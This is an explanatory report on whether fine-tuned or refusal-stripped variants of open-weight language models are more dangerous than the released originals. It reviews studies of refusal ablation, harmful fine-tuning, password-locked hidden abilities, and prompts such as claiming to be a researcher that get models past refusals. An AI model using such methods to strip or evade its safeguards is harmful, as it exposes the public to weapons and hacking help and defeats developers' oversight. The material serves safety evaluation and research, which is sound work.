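# When a fine-tuned or refusal-stripped AI model is more dangerous than the original

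## Original models, variants and safeguards

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to answer questions, write software and carry out other tasks. Developers usually train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some altered copies of these models refuse almost nothing, and others have had extra training in dangerous work, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. AI companies make such copies for testing, researchers make them for study, and members of the public make them and post them online.

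In what follows, the *original* is the model as its developer released it, and the *variant* is an altered copy. People disagree about how much danger the variant adds. It clearly helps with requests that the original refuses, but it seems to have inherited most of what it knows about weapons or hacking. This matters for deciding whether a company should publish a model for anyone to download, and what a safety test before publication should measure.

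### Weights, training and refusals

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis commissioned by governments, describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. What a model learns in training, such as chemistry, is stored in its weights, so anyone who has them can run the model, copy it or train it further. The weights are stored as a file. One model that OpenAI released for download has about 117 billion weights and related numbers, which take up 61 gibibytes, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

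Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and the network picks up broad knowledge from it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI reports 2.1 million hours of chip time for gpt-oss-120b. *Post-training* then turns the network into something people can use. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, or has it attempt tasks and rewards the better attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. *Fine-tuning* is the general term for training an existing model further on chosen data.

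Refusals come mostly from post-training. At that stage, OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. Refusals are therefore learned responses, stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Someone who downloads the weights gets the refusals too, but can remove them with further training.

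Safeguards on original models are also incomplete. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, including two whose safety training had already been removed, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. *Guardrails Under Test*, the article on the results, reports that models fully refused 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of cases, the model opened with a warning or a refusal and then supplied the content. Models complied 17 percent of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose, and 42 percent of the time when the user made the same request but claimed to be a researcher. The test used single questions with no follow-up and no jailbreaks, so a persistent user would presumably get more help. Original models already give some of this help, and any measure of how much more willing a variant is has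 to take that into account.

Safeguards in the weights can also limit what a model knows. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biology, out of its pretraining text. Where such filtering works, the model lacks the knowledge, and removing its refusals does not supply it.

### Safeguards outside the weights

*System safeguards* are protections that a developer puts around the model. They include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of how people use the service, and the power to close an abuser's account. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it described an elaborate set of these safeguards, none of which is in the model's own weights. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for misuse. When one detects a request related to, for example, cybersecurity or biology and chemistry, a less capable model answers instead and the user gets a notice.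 Anthropic said this happens in under 5 percent of sessions. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

Whether system safeguards work depends on who runs the model. People can use a *closed* model only through the developer's service, so the developer can filter every request and can withdraw the model entirely, as Anthropic did for a time with Fable 5. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download. (The term is broader than "open source" because many developers publish the weights but not the training data and code.) People who download a model run it on machines they own or rent, without the developer's filters, and they can switch off any filters they install themselves. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because the protections built into the company's own products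 do not come with the downloaded weights.

Bengio and colleagues describe a range of arrangements between full secrecy and full publication. In one, the developer lets customers fine-tune a closed model through its service, so they can use an altered copy without ever holding the weights.

### Two meanings of "base model"

Discussions of variants often compare them with "the base model", an ambiguous phrase. Bengio and colleagues use it for both the product of pretraining and the model a developer releases, within the same overview of how developers build a model. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) compare their refusal-free versions with the "base models", by which they mean the released, safety-trained models.

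The choice of baseline affects the answer. Compared with the pretrained model, a refusal-stripped variant would hardly look more willing to comply, because the pretrained model had not yet been trained to refuse. It would look much more capable, because ordinary post-training also teaches a model to reason through problems and use tools such as a web browser. Both impressions would be wrong about what the stripping did. Comparing the variant with the released model, which is the original as defined above, isolates the effect of the stripping. This report uses *pretrained model* for the earlier stage and avoids the term "base model".

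### What "no safeguards" can mean

People say a model has "no safeguards" in at least two different situations, and they often confuse both with a third, in which someone has trained the model to be better at something dangerous.

A *refusal-stripped variant* is a model whose weights someone has altered so that it no longer declines harmful requests. Developers call their own versions "helpful-only". *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study from a fellowship programme connected with Anthropic, defines these as models trained "to comply with all requests regardless of ethics or harm". However, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the helpful-only version of that model still occasionally refused, or did worse than it could, on a small fraction of biology tasks. Versions made by outsiders are called "uncensored" or "abliterated", a word that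 blends "ablation" and "obliteration".

A *capability-trained variant* has been trained further to make it better at a dangerous kind of task. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 this way by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 then scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of leading American models. (GLM-5.3 is strictly an original, because Z.ai presented it as a model in its own right, but its training is a useful example.) Capability training and refusal removal are separate processes, so someone who wants both effects has to do both, as OpenAI did when it built deliberately harmful versions of gpt-oss for internal testing.

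A developer can also switch off system safeguards without changing the weights. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has extra filters on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people and organisations and relaxes some of those filters. It keeps the refusals that are in the weights. In tests with malicious coding and computer-use requests, it refused about as often as other recent Claude models. Yet the card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" and the helpful-only version, which has different weights, as not including "any safeguards". The first phrase can only refer to the filters, while the second also covers the refusals. A reader who took the two phrases as equivalent would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's vetted customers have a model that never refuses.

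The distinction matters more for open-weight models. A person who downloads an open-weight original and adds no filters has an unaltered model without system safeguards. The only safeguards left are the model's refusals and the developer's choices about what to leave out of the training text.

### Why people make them

Testing is the main reason developers give for making modified versions of their own models. A model that refuses a test question gets no credit for it, even if it could have answered. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's results in several biological and chemical tests, including exercises in which experts try to plan an attack with the model's help, so it used several scores from an earlier helpful-only version. OpenAI had a further concern with gpt-oss, which it could not withdraw after publication. To find out what a well-equipped attacker could turn the model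 into, OpenAI modified it as such an attacker might. It did not release the resulting versions.

Another purpose is to serve customers whose legitimate work looks like an attack. A security engineer who probes an employer's software for vulnerabilities sends much the same requests as a criminal. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, the June predecessor of Mythos 5.1, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cyber filters lifted, and planned a similar programme for biologists. OpenAI similarly gives vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). "Unrestricted" could mean either the ordinary weights with fewer filters or a model with different weights.

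Some people who download a model want it free of restrictions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of open-weight models are available on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. This count of files doesn't show how many of their users want to cause harm and how many are simply tired of a model that refuses harmless questions.

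### The latency argument

Suppose a refusal-stripped variant gives competent help with something dangerous. The competence must have come from somewhere, and the obvious candidate is the original. The thought can be set out as an argument:

1. The variant's ability to do the dangerous task comes from the original's weights.
2. Making the variant added nothing dangerous to those weights. It only took away a tendency to decline.
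3. If a variant has nothing dangerous in it that its original lacked, the variant is no more dangerous than the original.
4. Therefore the variant is no more dangerous than the original.

This is the *latency argument*, which holds that any danger in the variant was already latent in the original. The argument appears to be valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The conclusion is that a variant and its original are equally dangerous, not that variants are safe. Zhao and Dong defend publishing their refusal-free models on different grounds, arguing that the open-weight originals of the time were too weak to pose significant risks. The latency argument would apply to an original of any strength.

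Developers rely on something close to premise 1 when they test this way. If Anthropic treats a helpful-only version's score as evidence about Mythos 5.1, it is assuming that removing refusals uncovers ability rather than creating it. But Anthropic gives its vetted customers Mythos 5.1 with refusals intact, and OpenAI did not release its stripped versions of gpt-oss. That may be ordinary caution, or it may be a sign that neither company believes premise 3. *Guardrails Under Test* gives a reason to doubt that premise: capability limits how much help a model could give, while the model's disposition determines how much of that help a user actually gets. Two models with the same upper limit could therefore do very different amounts of harm. A defender of the argument can reply that a disposition hardly counts as a safeguard if anyone can easily remove it, and that only the upper limit matters.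 Whether that reply works depends on how easy the removal is, and for whom.

Premise 1 needs attention first, because it is unclear what it takes for an ability to be "in" a set of weights. If any amount of retraining is allowed, almost every ability is in there, and the premise becomes trivial. Once this is defined, premise 2 can be tested by experiment. Stripping refusals might damage a model's skills or change its behavior in unintended ways. Training on dangerous tasks is meant to add skills, so the question is how much it adds. Premise 3 depends on what else people could have used without the variant, who holds the weights, and what the conversion requires of them.

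## What it means for a capability to be latent

The latency argument assumes that a variant's dangerous ability comes from the original's weights. Whether that is true depends on when a model counts as having an ability that nobody has seen it use. Some cases are easy. If a model declines to explain how a lock works and then explains it well to a user who claims to be a locksmith, it already had the ability when it declined. A network with random weights doesn't have the ability, even if it could explain locks after a year of training on text. The variants that worry people fall between these cases.

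### Succeeding if it tried

Philosophers often explain abilities in terms of what would happen if someone tried. For example, a person can swim if they would swim were they to try. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a version for machine learning, on which a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Because a program may have no intentions, a model counts as trying to do a task, on this account, when its output is best explained by its aiming at that task. As a rough test, if a model is translating a sentence, its output should change when the sentence's meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording of the instruction changes.

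A model that refuses to write malware has not attempted the task, so the refusal is not a failure and gives no evidence about what an attempt would produce.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes another definition, based on behavior over a stated set of inputs, under which a model can add if it gives the right sums for those inputs. Under a different definition, a model can add if any circuit inside it can perform addition, whether or not that circuit is ever active. This would directly settle whether a capability is latent, if anyone could apply it. That may be feasible for addition, but it is much harder to say which circuit to look for when the capability is breaking into a server, which probably draws on a great many smaller skills.

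### Packed glasses and live wires

An ability hidden by a refusal resembles what philosophers call a masked disposition. A disposition is a tendency such as fragility. On the simplest analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a glass is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. A glass packed in protective material would not break when struck, yet it still seems fragile, so philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility. Some philosophers treat ability itself as a disposition to succeed when trying, although Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this view inherits some of the conditional account's problems.

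The comparison between a latent capability and the fragility of a packed glass fits system safeguards almost perfectly. A filter sits outside the weights, as packing sits outside the glass, and removing it leaves the model unchanged. The comparison fits refusals less well, because training a model to refuse changes its weights, which is more like toughening the glass than packing it. If a jailbreak gets a competent answer from those same weights, the model already had the ability and the refusal was only masking it. A competent answer after fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the original model had the ability, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

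The encyclopedia illustrates how such evidence can mislead with a dead electrical wire connected to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before contact. The wire would conduct electricity if anyone touched it with a conductor, but only because of the device. Similarly, a long fine-tuning run could create an ability that evaluators meant only to reveal. To avoid this problem, the philosopher David Lewis proposed asking what the object would do if it kept the relevant intrinsic property throughout. For a language model, that presumably means holding the weights fixed.

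*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't effectively supply the capability. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition excludes abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out. That limit is sensible for a model that people can only prompt, but once the weights are public, it leaves out many of the most important cases.

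### Latent at what budget?

The definition has to allow some change to the weights, but allowing unlimited change makes it meaningless. Applying Z.ai's entire training process, including pretraining, to a file of random weights the size of GLM-5.3 would produce GLM-5.3, so on an unlimited budget its hacking ability was latent in the random weights. The same problem arises with fixed weights if the prompt is unlimited. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that, with unbounded computing and access to the fine-tuning data, an unaltered model can approximate its fine-tuned version through prompting alone.

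Latency therefore has to be relative to a budget. Call an ability *latent in a model at budget B* if:

1. the model does not reliably show the ability in ordinary use;
2. someone who spent no more than B could turn the model into a system that reliably does; and
3. the same spending would not produce the ability without the model.

The budget includes all the computing, time, skill, demonstrations, and information in prompts or training data used in the conversion. Condition 3 deals with cases like the French-English dictionary. A simple lookup program can use the dictionary to translate single words, so the dictionary supplies that ability and the language model adds little. "Reliably" also needs a figure, such as 80 percent of a fixed set of tasks, because a budget that gets a model to 50 percent may be far too small to get it to 80 percent.

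This makes latency a matter of degree. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman object to the simple conditional analysis because one glass can be more fragile than another, while a conditional is just true or false. Latent abilities can be ordered by the smallest budget that brings them out, so one that takes a sentence of prompting is less latent than one that takes a month of training.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, have worked out a precise relative of condition 2. They measure the budget in bits. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the cost is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it has access to the model:

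C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

If this length is at most b, the model is "(b, δ)-adaptable" to the task. The program might contain a compressed prompt, some training examples or a small add-on to the weights.

Such programs can be remarkably short. On grade-school mathematics problems, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of text, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. Post-training makes the remaining distance shorter still. The pretrained version of a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, whereas after post-training anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. (Training problems for this test were in the post-training data, which may explain part of the drop.)

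Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled place to draw a line between superficial and deep adaptations, so they study the whole trade-off between length and score. There is likewise no single value of B that makes an ability latent, and the value that matters depends on who might do the converting.

Bits also don't fully measure the budget. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Someone who already has the right 4,358 bits can use them at once, while someone who has to find them may need a lot of computing power or good data. No general method exists for computing the shortest program, so their figures are only upper limits on its length. An evaluator who tries hard and fails to bring out an ability has not ruled out a shorter program that would succeed.

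### Password-locked models

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give on a task. It is hard to check whether an elicitation method works, because when a model shows a new ability after fine-tuning, the training may have uncovered the ability or created it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look the same before training.

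Greenblatt and colleagues got around this in 2024 by deliberately hiding abilities in models. In one experiment, they trained a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters to write good programs only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it learned to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good performance by fine-tuning the model without using the password. They knew what a full recovery would look like because they could enter the password and see what the model could do. They repeated this for mathematics, multiple-choice questions, critiques of faulty code and a toy task.

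Very little fine-tuning was needed to restore the hidden performance. On tasks that called for a long answer, a single good demonstration often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Demonstrations from one category of mathematics problems also restored performance in the others, usually even when the researchers had locked each category with its own password.

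The quality of the demonstrations mattered as much as their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, outperformed Llama but often stayed well below their full ability, even with more demonstrations. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning for cases where they had no good demonstrations and could only mark answers right or wrong. This often worked, but not in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B so closely that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

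The experiment may make hidden abilities look easier to recover than they usually are, because it used models specially trained to do these tasks well. In a smaller experiment on the toy task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later, although the total was still small. Unlike these models, a model that refuses because of ordinary safety training has no password, so evaluators who restore an ability by fine-tuning usually lack an independent check that the model already had it.

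Donoway and colleagues look for a way to tell from the training itself. They add up how badly a model predicts each training example just before learning from it, and subtract what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − average loss of the finished model on new examples)

The total, called excess description length, estimates how many bits of generally useful information the training put into the weights. Training on random labels gives a value near zero, because nothing in the labels carries over to new cases.

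Donoway and colleagues use simplified examples to show how eliciting an ability differs from teaching one. Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely ways of handling a task. Seeing one example that fits only one of them removes ten bits of uncertainty about what to do, and the model can then use a skill it already has. If the model instead has to learn 100 separate concepts and each random example covers one, it takes about 519 examples on average to cover them all, and the model stays unreliable until then. These examples are illustrations and don't measure anything dangerous. Donoway and colleagues also show that the same model and data can give different totals under different training methods, so a budget should specify the method as well as the amount.

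### An ability behind a refusal

The definition applies most easily to a model that could explain something dangerous but declines to. Often it takes little effort to get the explanation. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, one sentence claiming to be a researcher was enough for some requests. Where prompting fails, altering the weights to remove refusals may succeed. If the model then answers chemistry questions competently, and the procedure involved no chemistry, the model must already have had that competence.

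A model stripped of its refusals may still not give its best answers. A commenter on Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues' *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) argued that a helpful-only model is not a full test, because testers have to fine-tune a model toward an attacker's goal to bring out everything it can do. Another commenter replied that getting past refusals doesn't require fine-tuning, and that eliciting stronger performance is a separate problem. Both can be right, since removing refusals may be enough to get a passable answer but not an excellent one.

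The article reports that refusal can also be latent. Three pretrained models already refused 48 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat-trained counterparts. In two of the three, chat training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. Commenters suspected that the pretraining text of those two contained chatbot output or had gone through safety filtering. But the third model, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, also refused about half the time. A refusal-stripped variant may therefore comply with harmful requests more often than the pretrained model does.

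### Was GLM-5.3's hacking ability latent in GLM-5.2?

An ability that takes substantial further training is a harder case. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model uses the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* quotes the company's announcement: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." Someone defending the latency argument could conclude that the hacking ability must have been in GLM-5.2 as well.

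| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known vulnerabilities), percent | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits for real vulnerabilities), score | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved with a two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |

The scores suggest that "hacking ability" is too coarse a term. GLM-5.2 was already good at finding vulnerabilities, so most of that ability was in plain view and not latent at all. The large change is in exploitation, which means turning a vulnerability into a working attack. (Z.ai describes its test conditions for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2, so the comparison may be inexact.)

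The easiest way to test whether exploitation at GLM-5.3's level was latent in GLM-5.2 is to give GLM-5.2 more time. Tripling the time limit on ExploitGym was clearly not enough, because GLM-5.2 went from 29 solved tasks to 39, whereas GLM-5.3 solved 105 within the shorter limit.

A model that fails a task once might succeed with repeated attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) distinguishes tasks that a model has practically no chance of solving from tasks that it can solve reliably within a finite computing budget. Z.ai's ExploitGym results come from single runs, so they don't show whether GLM-5.2 had practically no chance at a task it failed or would solve it one time in 20. At one in 20, sixty independent attempts have a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and an attacker can often check whether an exploit works. If many of the tasks that GLM-5.2 failed are like this,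 it had a latent capability for exploitation that sixty runs per task would usually reveal. Anyone with the model's weights and enough computing power could test this.

The budget Z.ai used for further training was enough, at least starting from the shared pretrained model. This training also satisfies condition 3, since post-training achieves almost nothing without a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached at most 1.1 percent on mathematics with a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B, against 67.6 percent with the pretrained version. But outsiders don't know how large Z.ai's budget was. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the training data specific to the model as undisclosed. Interconnects describes the post-training as "substantially extended", which suggests more than the handful of demonstrations that unlocked the password-locked models.

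It is also unclear how much of the training was about hacking. Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks, but its model card describes the cyber capability as "emergent" and reports that it developed faster than expected as post-training grew. GLM-5.3 also improved at ordinary programming, rising from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, so part of the gain in exploitation may come from being generally better at long programming tasks. In that case, an outsider who trained GLM-5.2 only on hacking exercises might see a smaller gain than Z.ai did. If Z.ai misjudged how fast the ability would grow, outsiders are unlikely to predict accurately the smallest training budget that would be enough.

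On this evidence, GLM-5.3's level of exploitation ability was probably latent in GLM-5.2 for anyone with a major AI developer's budget. Nothing Z.ai has published shows that a small group could have brought it out with its own budget. So the premise that the ability came from the original model's weights is roughly true for Z.ai but unproven for almost everyone else.

### Knowledge the model never learned

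Some abilities depend on facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examines the code numbers assigned to terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical catalogue. A symptom's name gives no clue to its code, but a pretrained model may still have a faint association between the two. With fine-tuning, models learned these pairings more accurately than pairings they had no trace of. A speculative explanation in the paper is that a faint association narrows the model's search to a few likely codes. The same pairing can be latent in one model and unknown to another.

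Fine-tuning on the full list can teach a model codes it never knew. Those codes were still not latent in it, because anyone who has the list can look them up without the model, and so condition 3 fails. Vergara-Browne and colleagues express a similar idea as the difference between the shortest program that does a task without the model and the shortest one that does it with the model:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

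They propose using this quantity to judge the release of open-weight models. If it is low for an unsafe task, publishing the weights does not make that task easier. The idea is still only a proposal because they have no good way to estimate the first term.

Dangerous abilities are rarely just lists of facts, and for them the definition can give an odd result. Suppose a model never saw a certain body of hazardous biology, perhaps because its developer filtered it out, but reads well and knows general chemistry. Given the missing papers, it might become competent, while a novice with the same papers might not. If so, the definition counts the ability as latent at a budget that includes the papers, even though the model never knew what was in them. The practical question is how hard the papers are to get and how many the model needs. If a few public articles are enough, the original model already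 had most of what the ability requires. If it takes thousands of documents, or data that only a few laboratories hold, then much of the variant's ability did not come from the original's weights, and the first premise of the latency argument fails.

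## What removing refusals changes

In the simplest case of latent ability, a model can give a good answer but refuses to. Removing its refusals then changes how often a user gets the answer, and perhaps nothing else. Researchers have tested this on models with half a billion to several hundred billion parameters.

### Willingness and ability

A model gives dangerous help only if it agrees to answer and the answer is right. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine the two in a measure they call *effective dangerous capability*, meaning a model's capacity to supply accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. For a given set of requests, it can be written as a product of two probabilities:

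effective dangerous capability = P(the model complies) × P(the answer is correct, given that the model complies)

Suppose, for illustration, that the original model complies with 5 percent of harmful requests and answers correctly in 80 percent of those cases. A version with refusals removed complies with 95 percent and answers correctly in 78 percent of those cases.

- Original: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4 percent
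- Variant: 0.95 × 0.78 = 0.74, or 74 percent

The variant is slightly less able than the original, yet its users get more than 18 times as many correct answers to harmful requests.

This example is a problem for the third premise of the latency argument, that a variant is more dangerous only if it contains something dangerous that the original lacked. The variant has no new knowledge, but it is far more dangerous if harm depends on how many correct answers people get. Someone who objects that refusals hardly count as a safeguard if anyone can remove them is in effect saying that 5 percent is too low a figure for the original. They may be right, but they have accepted that the first factor matters.

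The measure counts all correct answers equally, although one might remove the main obstacle to building a weapon and another might only repeat what is in textbooks.

### The Safety Gap study

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI applied this measure to 11 open-weight chat models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They define the *safety gap* as the difference between a released model's score and its score with safeguards removed.

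The researchers removed refusals in two ways. One was fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The other was *refusal ablation*, which edits the weights directly without training. They also fine-tuned some copies on 50 or 1,000 examples with only harmless answers, to see whether a well-meaning user could remove refusals by accident.

The study measured ability with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It counted whichever of the four answer letters the model rated most probable as the model's answer, so even a model inclined to refuse gave one. To measure willingness, it used a separate set of 1,111 harmful questions, written for the study with the help of an AI model, and an automated grader judged whether each response complied. Multiplying the two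 rates gives the estimate of effective dangerous capability.

The table shows the biology results, in percent, before and after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples. The products are calculated from the study's rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Product, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 57 → 57 | 2 → 58 | 1 → 33 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 66 → 67 | 3 → 70 | 2 → 47 |
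| Llama-3.1 8B | 73 → 73 | 0 → 73 | 0 → 53 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 83 → 82 | 39 → 81 | 32 → 66 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82 → 82 | 18 → 78 | 15 → 64 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 85 → 85 | 3 → 80 | 3 → 68 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 51 → 45 | 74 → 51 | 38 → 23 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 67 → 67 | 75 → 79 | 50 → 53 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75 → 75 | 43 → 98 | 32 → 74 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 81 → 82 | 20 → 95 | 16 → 78 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84 → 84 | 21 → 92 | 18 → 77 |

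In every model but the smallest Qwen, accuracy moved by no more than a point, while compliance usually rose a great deal.

The released versions of the smallest and largest Llama models score 1 and 3 percent, although the largest has 400 times as many parameters. After fine-tuning, they score 33 and 68 percent. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens with scale while the safeguarded models look roughly constant, so testing models with their refusals in place is misleading when anyone can download the weights.

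The gap between the original and stripped models' scores widens with model size, in large part because of how it is calculated. If the original model almost never complies, it scores close to zero regardless of its knowledge, so the gap nearly equals the stripped model's score. That score rises with size because larger models have more knowledge. After fine-tuning, accuracy is about 1.5 times as high for the largest Llama as for the smallest, and compliance is also higher.

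However, "roughly constant" is too strong for several of these models. The two 70-billion-parameter Llamas complied with many harmful requests as released, so their gaps are narrower than the 8-billion-parameter model's. In the Qwen family, the original models' scores fall from 50 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 18 percent for the largest, because the larger models refuse more. In both families, the largest model still has a much wider gap than the smallest.

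Refusal ablation was usually the more effective method. After ablation, Llama-3.1 8B complied with 98 percent of the biology requests, up from almost none, and two larger models complied with 100 percent. Ablation didn't work on the smallest Qwen, and the researchers could not make a good ablated version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

Harmless fine-tuning also removed many refusals. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 86 percent of the biology requests after training on the 1,000 harmless examples, more than after training on the 51 harmful ones. Many of the harmless examples were refusals of harmful requests. Someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary purposes and posts it online may therefore accidentally publish a version that refuses far less often.

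### What the scores leave out

The formula requires a model's accuracy on the harmful requests it agrees to answer. Dombrowski and colleagues instead measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves, because they knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. Publishing such a benchmark could be dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate would be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than the multiple-choice ones.

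Guessing also inflates the estimate. With four options, a model that knew nothing and answered every question would score 25 percent. Correcting for guesses would lower accuracy from 57 to about 43 percent for the smallest Llama, but only from 85 to 80 percent for the largest, so accuracy would rise more steeply with scale than it does in the table.

A bigger difficulty is that choosing the right option is easier than writing usable instructions. A student who can pick the correct reagent from a list of four may still be unable to plan a synthesis, let alone notice when one is going wrong. The study therefore shows that the model keeps its factual knowledge after its refusals are removed, but not that the variant can guide someone through a weapons project.

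The sample is also narrow, since both model families had fairly ordinary refusal training, without defences meant to withstand tampering. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) adds that its small datasets may not fully reveal a model's dangerous abilities, so the stripped models could be more capable than they appear.

Multiple-choice tests can show what an unaltered model knows about a question it would otherwise refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) rewrote the WMDP questions as open-ended ones and asked Llama-3.1 8B each question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions and almost none of the multiple-choice versions. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they tended to refuse in open-ended form as on questions they never refused.

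This is good evidence for the latency argument's first premise, at least for factual knowledge. Nobody had altered these weights, so the models already had the knowledge they declined to share. It is also a reason not to treat a multiple-choice score as a measure of safety, since a model that refuses every dangerous request in conversation could score the same as one that refuses none.

Epifantsev and colleagues also looked at why the question format matters. On open-ended questions, the tendency to refuse builds up gradually through the model's layers. It never develops on multiple-choice questions, where the model selects an answer letter in its middle layers. When they disabled ten of the components in Llama that most favoured an answer letter, the probability of a word that opens a refusal rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. Disabling ten randomly chosen components had almost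 no effect. The result was weaker in Qwen, so the explanation is less certain for that model.

### Refusal as a direction

People can remove a model's refusals without removing its knowledge of chemistry, even though both are in the same weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a particular combination of the numbers, and researchers often find that moving along one direction corresponds to a recognisable change, such as from negative to positive sentiment.

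Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing. To test whether this direction controls refusal, they erased it from the activations, and models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, the information could be dangerous.

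Editing the weights can make the same erasure permanent, so that the model no longer produces any activity along that direction. Dombrowski and colleagues used this ablation. It removes one dimension out of thousands, and the model's knowledge of chemistry is apparently spread over the rest. Epifantsev and colleagues checked this more directly. When they removed the refusal direction while a model answered multiple-choice questions, it chose essentially the same letters.

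The edit also supports the second premise of the latency argument, that making the variant adds nothing dangerous to the weights. Finding the direction requires examples of harmful requests but not of harmful answers, so the procedure adds no hazardous information. Fine-tuning on harmful answers could add some, although 51 short examples can hardly account for a model's knowledge of biology.

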